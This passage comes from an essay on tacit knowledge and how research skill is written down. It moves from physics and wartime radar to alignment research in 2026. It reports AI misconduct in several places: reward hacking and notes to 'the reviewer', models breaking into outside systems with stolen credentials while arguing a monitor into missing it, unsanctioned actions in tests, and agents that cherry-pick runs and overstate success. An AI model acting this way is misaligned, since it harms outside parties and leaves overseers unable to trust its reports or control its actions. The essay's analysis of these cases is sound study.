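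Members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. The Glasgow group then tried 20 different suspensions on a piece of sapphire that Checkhov had left, without getting near the Russian figures. When they wrote to him, he looked in the Moscow notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had said. They still believed him, because they had watched him work. He came back in June 1999 with another piece, and after about 90 hours in the laboratory that week, they measured a Q of more than 10⁸. One of the group later repeated the measurement at Stanford, on an American crystal and with no Russian present.

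Checkhov hung the crystal from fine Chinese silk, where the Glasgow group had used steel piano wire. He kept the thread very short, which made it less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal. He made most of his trials in a poorer vacuum, which halved the two and a half hours that the Glasgow group had spent pumping before each trial. He also made tiny changes for days before he believed a value, whereas the Glasgow group would have accepted one that came up several times in a morning.

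Some of this was in a book by Braginsky and two colleagues, available in English since 1985. They wrote that a film of fat, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal, and included a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread. But a reader could easily take the drawing as schematic, and the instruction did not specify how much fat to use. Too much made the crystal wobble, and too little made the thread stick and slip. Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it over the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists took up the ear method and found that only some of them had suitable skin, so they recorded in their notebook whose grease was on which thread.

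Collins divides what passes between laboratories in this way into five kinds:

- Concealed knowledge, which people keep back or a journal has no room for.
- Mismatched salience, where the expert does not realise what the learner needs to hear and the learner does not know what to ask.
- Ostensive knowledge, which people can show or point to but not describe, such as the right amount of grease.
- Unrecognised knowledge, where the expert does something that matters without knowing that it matters.
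- Uncognised knowledge, such as the ability to speak grammatically, which people use without knowing how.

Collins found no sign of uncognised knowledge passing between Moscow and Glasgow. Most of what had delayed the Glasgow group could be put into words once somebody had noticed it, and much of it is in his article. Success did not require a visit either. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly mentioned that it had independently reproduced the Russian results, using tungsten wire.

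### Judgement that retires with its owners

Books can also outlast everyone who knows how to use them. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that this could happen with nuclear weapons. Designing them, they say, takes skills specific to the work, which exist in people rather than documents and which a newcomer learns from an experienced designer or through long trial and error. If the designers die without successors, anyone who started again would to some extent be reinventing the technology, even with the documents in hand.

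Mackenzie and Spinardi gave their evidence more briefly in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* Later national programmes set out to copy the first one. The Soviet programme had a detailed description of the original, and the British programme had scientists who had worked on it, but both took longer than the original. The two sociologists also interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories, who were emphatic that their computer programs, some with up to a million lines, had not removed the need for human judgement. The United States then had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling.

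The timing of the later programmes is weak evidence about skill, because they also had to build up industries and produce materials, and the Soviet programme had to do so in a country devastated by war. The interviews are more direct evidence of the role of judgement, though designers have an obvious interest in saying that nobody can replace them. Ritchie (2023) still uses the argument in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, listing the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things needed to make disarmament hard to reverse.

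### The economists' case

Cowan, David and Foray (2000) offered what they called a sceptical economist's guide to tacit knowledge in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*. They thought scholars were using the term for almost anything that nobody had written down. Kimble sets out their argument in detail in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*.

Cowan and his colleagues start from the idea of a codebook, an agreed dictionary of terms and rules that people need in order to understand a message. They accept that some knowledge cannot be put into words but set it aside as "not very interesting". They concentrate on knowledge that people could put into words but apparently have not. In some of these cases, they argue, a codebook exists, but group members know it so well that they never consult it. An observer who sees nobody using a manual wrongly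 concludes that the knowledge is tacit. They think many studies of scientists at work have made this mistake.

In other cases there is no codebook because nobody has had enough reason to write one. People who agree about what they are doing can work together for years without spelling it out, and whether they ever do depends on whether the benefit justifies the work. The first text in a field takes more work than later additions because its writers have to settle the concepts and vocabulary. If the activity keeps changing, somebody also has to keep revising the text.

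In the simplest model, if a text costs F to write and saves each of n readers an amount s, it is worth writing when ns is greater than F. A full manual for the TEA laser would have had seven British laboratories as readers in 1971, and its authors would have been helping their competitors. The Series had far more readers, and its direct cost came to about $3.30 for each copy sold by March 1951, less than half the price of a volume.

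Teaching in person also takes experts away from their own work. One of the laser's inventors calculated that he had travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement, and said that demands for lectures and conference appearances had stopped his development work all that year.

Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002), in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, object that the economists fail to distinguish knowledge of facts from knowledge of how to do things. They also argue that most useful knowledge is a mixture of tacit and codified, and that codifying it is not always progress. Kimble gives an example from Xerox. In its early efforts to record its staff's knowledge, the company concentrated on how it thought they should do their work and ignored what they had learned in practice, which turned out to be vital. He also reports Paul Duguid's logical objection that readers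 who need a codebook to understand a text may need another to understand the codebook, and so on without end, unless at some point they simply know how to read it.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Collins points out in *Codes, Signs and the Explicit* that "tacit" can describe knowledge that people have not put into words or knowledge that they cannot. His definition in the sapphire study covers both. The laboratory studies therefore show that people did not learn from the texts they had, which is compatible with the economists' view that somebody could have written a better text. Collins has also moved some way towards the economists' view. Knowledge Problem (2010), an economics blog, quotes him as saying that the one real mystery left is collective tacit knowledge, the kind that people share as members of a society.

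### What the wartime books suggest

The economists can point to how quickly people wrote once somebody paid them to. Sternhell and Thorndike turned the Navy's folklore into a book within a year of the war's end. OSRD paid the Rad Lab's authors solely to write, and their series came out while the Los Alamos series stalled. Feldmeier printed the kind of workshop detail that the laser articles left out. Lawson's threshold curves let designers manage without a skill that operators could not describe.

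Bell's engineers quickly copied the magnetron from a specimen, but they were among the best tube makers in the world. Collins argues that engineers can learn how to make a device by taking it apart only if they could almost have designed it themselves. A computer engineer of the valve era, for example, could have learned nothing usable from an integrated circuit. If Collins is right, Bell's success supports the economists less than it seems to.

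Some of Feldmeier's own instructions support the sociologists. To tell good copper from bad copper that looks much the same, a reader has to see several pieces of each, preferably with someone who knows which is which. Small gaps like this matter because their effects compound. A builder who gets each of Feldmeier's 25 or so critical operations right 99 times in 100 will finish 78 per cent of the tubes successfully, but one who gets each right 95 times in 100 will finish only 28 per cent. A book could therefore teach nearly everything about every step, and most of its reader's tubes could still fail.

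The economists are probably right that most of what the wartime groups left unwritten could have been written down, but their explanation of why it wasn't is less convincing. A sentence saying that the laser's electrodes need not be accurate would have been easy to print, but nobody knew that anyone needed to be told. The search for such sentences could be called a cost of writing, but if every gap counts as a cost that nobody chose to pay, no observation could count against the theory. In practice the search needs a learner, as when the Glasgow group found out what mattered about the thread by watching Checkhov use a different one.

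### What a textbook of method could carry

Morse and Kimball's book raises a further problem, because much of the knowledge needed for operations research belonged to the Navy. *The heuristics of war* (Thomas 2007) examines the pre-war physics of Morse and of Patrick Blackett, the most prominent leader of British operations research. Their research was very different, but both men saw science as a creative act that depended on the individual's skill and judgement. When they turned to war, they found that military planners already had technically sophisticated rules of thumb. According to Thomas, the scientists learned these rules and examined them as critically as they were used to examining their own work, rather than trying to replace them.

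Thomas returned to the point in an essay for an anthropology blog, CASTAC's *Negotiating Expertise*. He quotes a 1953 lecture in which Blackett described operational research as slow work by scientists who had "soaked themselves in the atmosphere of an operational command", and denied that it meant a bright scientist telling the experts what to do. The experts in Blackett's account are the officers, and Thomas adds that they could generally judge for themselves whether a study had helped them.

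In the depth-charge case, Coastal Command's officers had already supplied the question, the possible settings and the reasons for each. The analysts added a calculation and a missing fact, which was where the submarines had been. Morse and Kimball could print both, but a reader who went to work for a department store would find different rules of thumb and have to learn them from the people who used them. Some of the military's rules were presumably in manuals that officers no longer needed to open, which would make those manuals a codebook in the economists' sense. If so, an outsider could have read part of what Blackett's scientists absorbed by sitting in headquarters.

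Readers could learn the calculations from a textbook, since anyone with the right records can work out a sweep rate correctly at the first attempt. A textbook could also include warnings, such as the one against judging convoys by the number of ships sunk per attack.

Choosing a measure for a new operation is harder to teach through printed cases, because they leave out most of the irrelevant records. A reader could practise by stopping before the answer and picking a measure, much as readers of *Threshold Signals* could guess where the echoes were in its photographs. Each photograph has one right answer, but two competent analysts might defend different measures for the same convoy, so a reader working alone cannot easily tell a bad choice from an unusual one.

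The Navy's first analysts had no textbook, but they already had scientific training and could question officers at the bases every day. Morse and Kimball's book could not provide that training or access to officers, though it probably saved time for readers who had both.

### Signs that a text has not carried the skill

Readers may be able to repeat a text without being able to do what it describes. For example, the students at MIT's Radar School who wrote about "polished iron beads" had remembered the lecture fairly well. To test whether readers have the skill, a writer has to set a task whose result does not depend on wording, such as making a laser work or a tube oscillate. Operations research has no test that clear. The closest would be to have readers give advice on an unfamiliar operation from its records, then ask the officer in charge whether the advice was worth taking.

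Readers' calls to the authors are useful evidence of what the text leaves out. One reader may call only out of caution, but if several ask the same question, the text is missing a sentence that the author can add. If readers keep asking about the same step afterward, it may need a demonstration.

When readers succeed only after a visit, the writer should ask what they changed when they got home. In the sapphire case, a new edition could include the length of the thread, the silk and the poorer vacuum, but readers would still have to see how much grease to use. The writer can also have someone who has only read the text teach a third person. If the pupil fails, as did the two who tried to learn the laser second-hand, the reader may have learned the details but not the skill.

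Failure can also have causes that better instructions would not fix. The Glasgow group spent three weeks on a crystal that was not as good as they had been told. Readers also need to know how much failure is normal, and Collins suggests that experimenters publish this. In his invented example, the first result took 17 months and about 165 day-long runs, and a new sample now takes about seven two-hour runs. Someone who had failed twenty times would learn from these figures that it was too early to stop.

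Readers who give up are the hardest to detect. One British group told Collins that it had built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working TEA laser. The copy did not work, the group could not explain why, and it gave up. If the group had been following a book, the authors might never have heard from it, and the sales figures would not have shown the failure.

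## What alignment researchers have written down and what stays in the laboratories

Alignment researchers publish frequently, but nobody has organised their know-how into anything like the Rad Lab's series. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third in a yearly series, is a useful catalogue of about 800 links sorted by research programme. It draws on the year's alignment papers and forum posts but leaves out privately shared documents and chat servers. It acknowledges that it mostly captured work on problems that somebody could already write a paper about. One of its aims was to help readers find "who to talk to for actual information".

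Much of this work concerns large language models. A laboratory first trains a model to predict text, then improves it in a second stage called post-training. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks in artificial settings called environments. A program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In a badly designed environment, the model can score well by using a trick instead of doing the intended work, which researchers call reward hacking.

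### Textbooks, courses and advice

Newcomers can learn theory from the *AI Safety Atlas*, an online textbook from the French Center for AI Safety, and procedure from ARENA, a course of programming exercises. ARENA's students build a small language model and later examine how such models produce their answers. They soon find out whether their code works by running it. But somebody else has chosen the problem and made sure it has a solution, as with the queueing exercises that operations research students learned to solve.

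Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, came closer to Morse and Kimball's chapters on method in a series of posts in 2025. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. Nanda divides a project into exploring, understanding and writing up, and treats research taste (judging which problems are worth pursuing and which results to believe) largely as trained intuition. He thinks it develops slowly because a researcher may wait months to find out whether a problem was worth choosing. The posts give advice and some reasons for it, but readers still have to wait for the results of their own projects to develop that intuition.

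### Accounts of training

Two of the fullest accounts of training a model come from organisations that gave their models away. In 2022 Meta published the logbook its engineers kept while training OPT-175B, which records hardware failures and restarts. In 2025 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, published *The Smol Training Playbook*. It explains how a team trained a much smaller model and describes a fault that made them start again after a trillion tokens (short pieces of text). Both accounts cover procedures and failures, but mostly for training in general rather than for alignment.

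Anthropic does not release its Claude models for others to copy, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of failures in training. In February 2026 its engineers discarded three days of reinforcement learning on a model called Mythos Preview. The model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. It was also earning a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

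By spring Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. It also discovered that in some runs it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. Anthropic tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. In April the company stopped all changes to its environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. During that time it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments it was using for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks.

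Another laboratory could learn from this what to look for. The post also gives outside testers instructions specific enough to follow. Testers should confirm that a task can be solved, because a model given an impossible one often looks for another way to finish it. Before the real test, they should have the model try to escape from its sandbox, the closed computer system where the test runs. They should also word limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts ("You do not have internet access"). Like Feldmeier's advice on copper, these rules are easy to state once somebody has run into the problem.

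### Tools and system cards

A shared tool lets people carry out a procedure without first learning every step. Anthropic's Petri, which is on Arb Research's list, uses one model to play the users and computer systems that a second model deals with, and a third to score the conversations. A researcher can run it in an afternoon, much as a designer could read a value off one of Marcuvitz's graphs. The graph gave the right answer for a given gap, but Petri's user has to decide which situations to try and whether a bad score means anything outside the test.

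Laboratories publish most of their measured data in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Arb Research found that a large part of OpenAI's public safety work was now in system cards of about 60 pages. Even a long card may omit how the laboratory made the model. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller one, saving researchers several weeks. The 81-page system card does not mention this work, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026).

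### Incident reports

The most detailed recent writing followed a series of accidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations while the company was testing the models' hacking skills. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's set-up had left the connection open.

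Anthropic published a much longer assessment in September, with a fourth incident that its first search had missed. In the worst of the four, a model called Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside computers installed. One of them leaked login details, and the model used these to enter a security company's database. During the incident, its chain of thought mostly described the internet as a simulation. In July Anthropic had largely accepted that the model believed this. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the model wrote.

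Its researchers had tested the belief by showing separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence by itself. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so after only about 1 per cent of its actions. The researchers also replayed parts of the incident with a reminder of which systems the model was allowed to touch. The model stopped at once in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder came last, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier.

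Anthropic describes the limits of each method it used, such as that the wording of a question changed the model's answers and that altered transcripts could not perfectly reproduce the original situation. It published the full Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check or extend the analysis. It also reported that one of its language-model monitors would probably have missed the incident. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted Mythos 5's argument that nothing was real. When the researchers removed the chain of thought, the monitor flagged about half.

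The September assessment therefore gives procedure, measured data and failures, but less theory, because Anthropic could not find a single root cause. The company says it will now publish such findings regularly. In October it published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), about tests by the British government's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. An independent report came out alongside it.

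### What the publications leave out

Abandoned approaches seldom get a publication of their own. Arb Research lists 14 outputs for Google DeepMind in 2025, and only one has a title about a team moving away from a line of work. The team had been using sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into parts that people can try to interpret, and found that a simpler method was better at detecting harmful requests. Counting titles is a crude measure because researchers can also report failures inside other papers, but a reader looking for dead ends would have to search all of those papers.

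One abandoned approach became public because of an incident. When Anthropic trained Mythos 5, it had a few early environments meant to teach a model to give up when it met a legitimate obstacle. Staff suspected, on weak evidence, that these also made the model lazy. They trained one version with the environments and one without, and also changed some other rewards in the second. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation they had seen between earlier runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. After the incident, Anthropic called removing the environments a mistake.

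This is a rare public account of how a laboratory decided whether a result was real. But Anthropic gives no figures for the difference or for the usual variation between runs, so readers cannot tell whether the decision was reasonable at the time or practise making a similar one. Anthropic also writes that all its training environments must now meet an agreed specification, but it does not set out the specification or say how many environments it has.

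The *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes another decision that depended on staff judgement. Anthropic had to determine whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate the work of its junior researchers. The model already had top scores on most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Lawson's group had given up a similar method for radar because observers' opinions differed widely. The 16 employees may well have been right, but an outsider could not learn from the survey how to reach the same conclusion.

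Outsiders are not even sure what tasks the researchers do. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, used published literature and brainstorming to list more than sixty tasks involved in research at a leading AI company. It asked readers to point out any it had missed.

Some of the missing knowledge is already written down, so it is secret rather than tacit, as the magnetron was before the Tizard mission. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR non-public information about their models' abilities and how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies then approved what METR could disclose.

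Taste would be harder to write down even if nothing were secret. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that alignment is a young field with few examples of good work and few experts who can give feedback. He thinks people can judge experimental work in the field much as they judge ordinary science, but have more trouble with conceptual work, where often the only test is to think about the argument. Researchers disagree about which existing conceptual work is good, so anyone writing a handbook of taste for it would have to decide whose taste to record.

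### Two tests of research judgement

AI agents, models that can run programs and work for days without help, offer a new way to study what can be learned from published material. They have been trained on a vast amount of public text, including research papers and code, but have never worked beside an experienced researcher. In 2026, two groups tested whether such agents could do original machine learning research.

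Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference, but had not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models take on and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data a model receives no longer resemble the data it is suited to. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for model use, separate money for experiments, and full access to the web. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

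| | Personas | Changed data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, out of 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Originality, out of 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Overall score, out of 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Share of the $3,000 spent | just over a third | about 40 per cent |
| References in the agent's paper | 16 | 36 |
| References in the original paper | 52 | 69 |

Both overall scores are clear rejections, but the agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

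The agents also began with sensible ideas, which both reviewers said resembled their own first approaches. They dropped the more ambitious ones after small tests on invented or hand-picked data. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours, and spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for gave no advantage. One reviewer called that conclusion a "huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

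Each agent could also have other AI systems review its drafts. These reviews contained many of the criticisms that the human experts later made, but listed the fatal ones among many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. The model found a better source of data, but spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly.

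*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a numerically scored test in which Epoch AI asked agents to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. For comparison, Epoch used a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The two main models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time for training and no internet access.

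Neither method came close to matching SDPO's improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of it, but it also made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of time and left out gains from outside the rules, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models nevertheless reported success, partly by repeating nearly identical training runs and choosing the best results. If a method has no effect and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of ten runs will, on average, score about 1.5 points above the true mean. A reader who sees only that score will think the method works. The models' reasoning shows they recognised the problem. Fable 5 described some of its runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model that happened to score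 well). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's omitted them.

Epoch AI also tried newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and gave Fable 5 the text of the paper in a separate experiment. None matched the original result.

### Whether the missing skill is tacit

These results fit the idea that publications have passed on engineering skill better than judgement. Programmers have published huge amounts of working code, while researchers have published far less about when to abandon an idea. A program that fails also usually produces an error message, which a badly chosen experiment does not. AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) had already judged that engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

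The clearest evidence is an instruction that did not work. In trial runs, Kirgis and colleagues saw agents commit themselves too early, so for the main runs they told the agents to explore for at least 48 hours before writing, unless a second agent judged that they had explored enough. The agents acknowledged the exploration rules early in the run and later ignored them. The rule was written down and easy to understand, but it covered only how long to explore, which is a small part of knowing how to do it.

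The agents' own weaknesses could also explain that failure. They exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which takes no tacit knowledge to follow. They also lost track of instructions during long projects and misjudged how much they could do in an hour. A human newcomer with the same reading might not share these weaknesses. Neither study gave the task to human newcomers, so we can't tell whether the literature lacked something or the agents failed to use what it contained. The SDPO experiments have the same problem. The paper may have left out something that its readers needed, as the laser articles did, or the models may have been poor at following it.

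The Kirgis study is also small, with only two research questions, and its reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The reviewers might have preferred their own approaches, and members of the core team disclosed that they were already sceptical of runaway self-improvement by AI. The researchers disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become locked into early conclusions. Although the personas question is close to alignment, both studies tested machine learning research generally.

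Newer models may do better. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in November that models usually matched or beat skilled people on its coding and optimisation tasks, and were improving on tasks that are hard to score. But models from the same month still had trouble with ordinary research work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

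A later model could pass a test like the one Kirgis and colleagues set without anyone having put research judgement into writing. The model might have acquired that judgement through practice, as radar operators acquired their skill, and be no better than they were at explaining it to a beginner.

### Learning from people

For now, alignment researchers pass on much of their judgement in person. MATS, one of the field's main mentoring programmes, places newcomers with established researchers for about three months. A mentor can tell a newcomer to stop an experiment in its second week, advice the newcomer could not get from a published paper. The number of places depends on how many experienced researchers can spare the time, and the same researchers would have to write any handbook.

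Knowledge also moves when staff change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, joined Anthropic in 2024. Arb Research lists Leike as the head of a team there and notes that OpenAI has no named successor to Superalignment. Such moves can spread methods between companies, but the first company may no longer be able to ask departed researchers about the papers they wrote there.

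Outside assessors are a newer route. In 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. For the investigation of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic gave METR an initial eight weeks of access to transcripts and allowed its employees to share confidential information.

That access includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and the two sides can agree to extend the eight weeks. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR also used each participating company's most capable internal models and could read the models' raw chains of thought. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, so its staff may be able to see how a company's practice changes.

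These assessors are well placed to notice what insiders take for granted, as the Glasgow physicists did when they watched Checkhov hang his crystal. But the companies let them in to judge risks rather than to learn the craft and teach it. An assessor who discovers how a team decides to trust a result may have no reason to explain it in a report, and may need the company's approval to publish it, as METR did for non-public information in the *Frontier Risk Report*.

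## Which wartime conditions alignment lacks

Even an assessor with permission to publish everything would need time, money and an editor to turn notes into a book. In 1945 the wartime groups had all three, as well as expert reviewers, a workable clearance rule and subjects that suited writing. Alignment researchers have some of these and substitutes for others.

### A time when the work stops

The Rad Lab's staff could write because they had no more radar to build. The Navy's operations research group stayed open, but its analysts also had a lull because the submarine war was over. Alignment research has no such end date, so its researchers have to write while the work is still going on. Some of the Rad Lab's staff were in that position in the winter of 1944 and protested against writing in wartime.

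The nearest equivalent so far came on 30 November 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that make models more capable to alignment and related projects.

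One hundred people writing full time for six weeks would do about eleven and a half person-years of work. By Buderi's figure of 250 authors and editors, the Rad Lab's 27 volumes took about 125 person-years in the first half of 1946, or under five per volume. So the people Anthropic moved could in principle have drafted two volumes during the delay. But Anthropic moved them to do alignment work rather than write about it, and the experienced researchers they joined probably became busier training them.

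The newcomers could still help a future author. An engineer from a pretraining team knows how to run large experiments but not what alignment researchers take for granted. The questions such engineers ask in their first month would show what nobody has written down, and a colleague could record them with very little effort.

The delay also stopped very little. Lifland (2026) notes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that Anthropic's research and development continued. His group estimates from its model that the delay will set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. A LessWrong reader replying to StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had reached a natural gap between pretraining runs and would use the time for post-training. The closing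 of the Rad Lab was clearly not a gap between projects, but outsiders cannot easily check whether Anthropic's delay is one.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later models more capable. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that such a rule would delay superintelligence by about 37 days, because researchers would keep using the best model already in use. Even the 60-day wait that Amodei proposes for the whole industry would delay it by only about four months, less than the year or so that the Rad Lab's authors spent on most of their manuscripts.

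A full stop would be closer to demobilisation. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate, and Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses the 14-day rule as hopelessly inadequate. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But a company that pauses after a breach has an urgent investigation to run, so its staff are unlikely to have time to write a textbook.

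DuBridge recalled in Henney's volume that long-range research at the Rad Lab always struggled against the pressure to finish equipment. A sister laboratory at Columbia University made much of the progress on one-centimetre radar, partly because its organisers had purposely isolated it from that pressure. This suggests that an AI company could isolate a few writers in the same way instead of stopping its other work.

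### The payer, the editor and the rival

OSRD paid for the Rad Lab's research and for the writing, and the president had asked how the government could publish the results. No public body has a comparable role in alignment. Most of the work happens inside companies that answer to investors, and many different funders pay for the rest. For example, Arb Research lists the British and Canadian AI safety institutes, two charitable foundations, and industry laboratories as funders of research on making models forget dangerous knowledge. Each funder could require publication from the people it pays, but not from the whole field.

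Legislation could provide part of the missing power. Amodei proposes a law that would make companies assess the risks of each new frontier model and publicly disclose serious incidents. Such a law would produce more reports like the one Anthropic wrote about its cybersecurity tests, but it would not require anyone to explain how to do good alignment research.

Ridenour's office could ask for a missing chapter, settle the notation and choose who wrote what. Alignment has shared standards but no comparable editor. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes two standards that its staff helped to write. STREAM sets out what companies should report to show that their evaluations are rigorous, and so far concentrates on chemical and biological weapons. AEF-1 covers the independence, access and openness of outside evaluations. These standards serve some of the same purposes as Linford's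 style manual, but they don't give anyone the authority to commission missing chapters.

Even the head of a company may not have an editor's authority. Arb Research quotes Altman as saying that he very rarely gets to have anybody work on anything, because researchers work on what they choose. Companies do control what they publish about themselves. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, yet Amodei admitted in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, takes this as a concession that a long report can still be incomplete. Insiders also edited the Series, and its catalogue of magnetrons left out the unsuccessful designs.

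Alignment has something like Bell's review of the Rad Lab's manuscripts. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own alignment tests on each other's models, and each published its findings. Arb Research lists both reports. But the companies were testing finished models, while Bell's engineers read drafts that explained how things worked. A company that let a rival read such a draft today might give away methods it still uses to compete. METR doesn't sell models, so its evaluators can read more, which makes them a better substitute for Bell as reviewers of confidential work.

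### Clearance and commercial secrecy

The officers who cleared the Series struck out doubtful topics before anyone had written about them. AI companies usually decide what to withhold later in the process. For example, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did not want confidential details to help its competitors move faster.

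METR could still publish its main conclusions. One was that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Readers can use that estimate but cannot learn from it how to make a similar one, because they cannot see most of what METR's researchers considered.

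METR's procedure is better than the wartime one at telling readers what was withheld. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers of the Series have no list of the topics that the officers cut.

Alignment lacks an outline-stage rule, but companies could adopt one now. They would find it harder to copy the declassification that came with peace, because a company has reasons for secrecy as long as it has competitors.

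### Stable theory and repeated operations

Maxwell's equations were about eighty years old when Schwinger applied them to waveguides, and they have not changed since. Alignment has no theory that settled. Arb Research describes two research programmes that start from very different assumptions. People who improve models step by step through training tend to assume that a model will not deceive them unless it has learned to, while people who work on "control" begin by supposing that a model is misaligned and actively trying to get round its safeguards. An author could not write one theoretical chapter for both groups.

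They do share statistics, however, and a volume could rely on that kind of theory. For example, if someone repeats the same training run ten times and picks the one with the best score, that score tends to overstate how good the run is, whatever anyone believes about deception.

Repetition is the only one of these conditions that alignment researchers have more of than the Navy did. They can start a model from the same point hundreds of times, whereas the Navy could not rerun a convoy crossing under the same conditions. In the British government's tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21 per cent. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 35 per cent. The top of that range is about three times the bottom, a difference of one hemibel, so 43 runs are just about enough for a first look by Morse and Kimball's standards.

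Decisions about whole models resemble the large fleet battles that Morse and Kimball thought too few and too complicated to study by counting. Anthropic chose between two versions of Mythos 5 only once, and the next model will differ in many ways.

### Five objections to a written series

A proposal to write up alignment research would face several objections. Some follow from positions that named people hold. The others, and all the replies, are inferences from the wartime record and the recent evidence.

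A sceptic could say that AI changes so quickly that the material would be out of date before anyone read it. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a hemibel (roughly a factor of three) every six months. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, although the horizons themselves were less certain.

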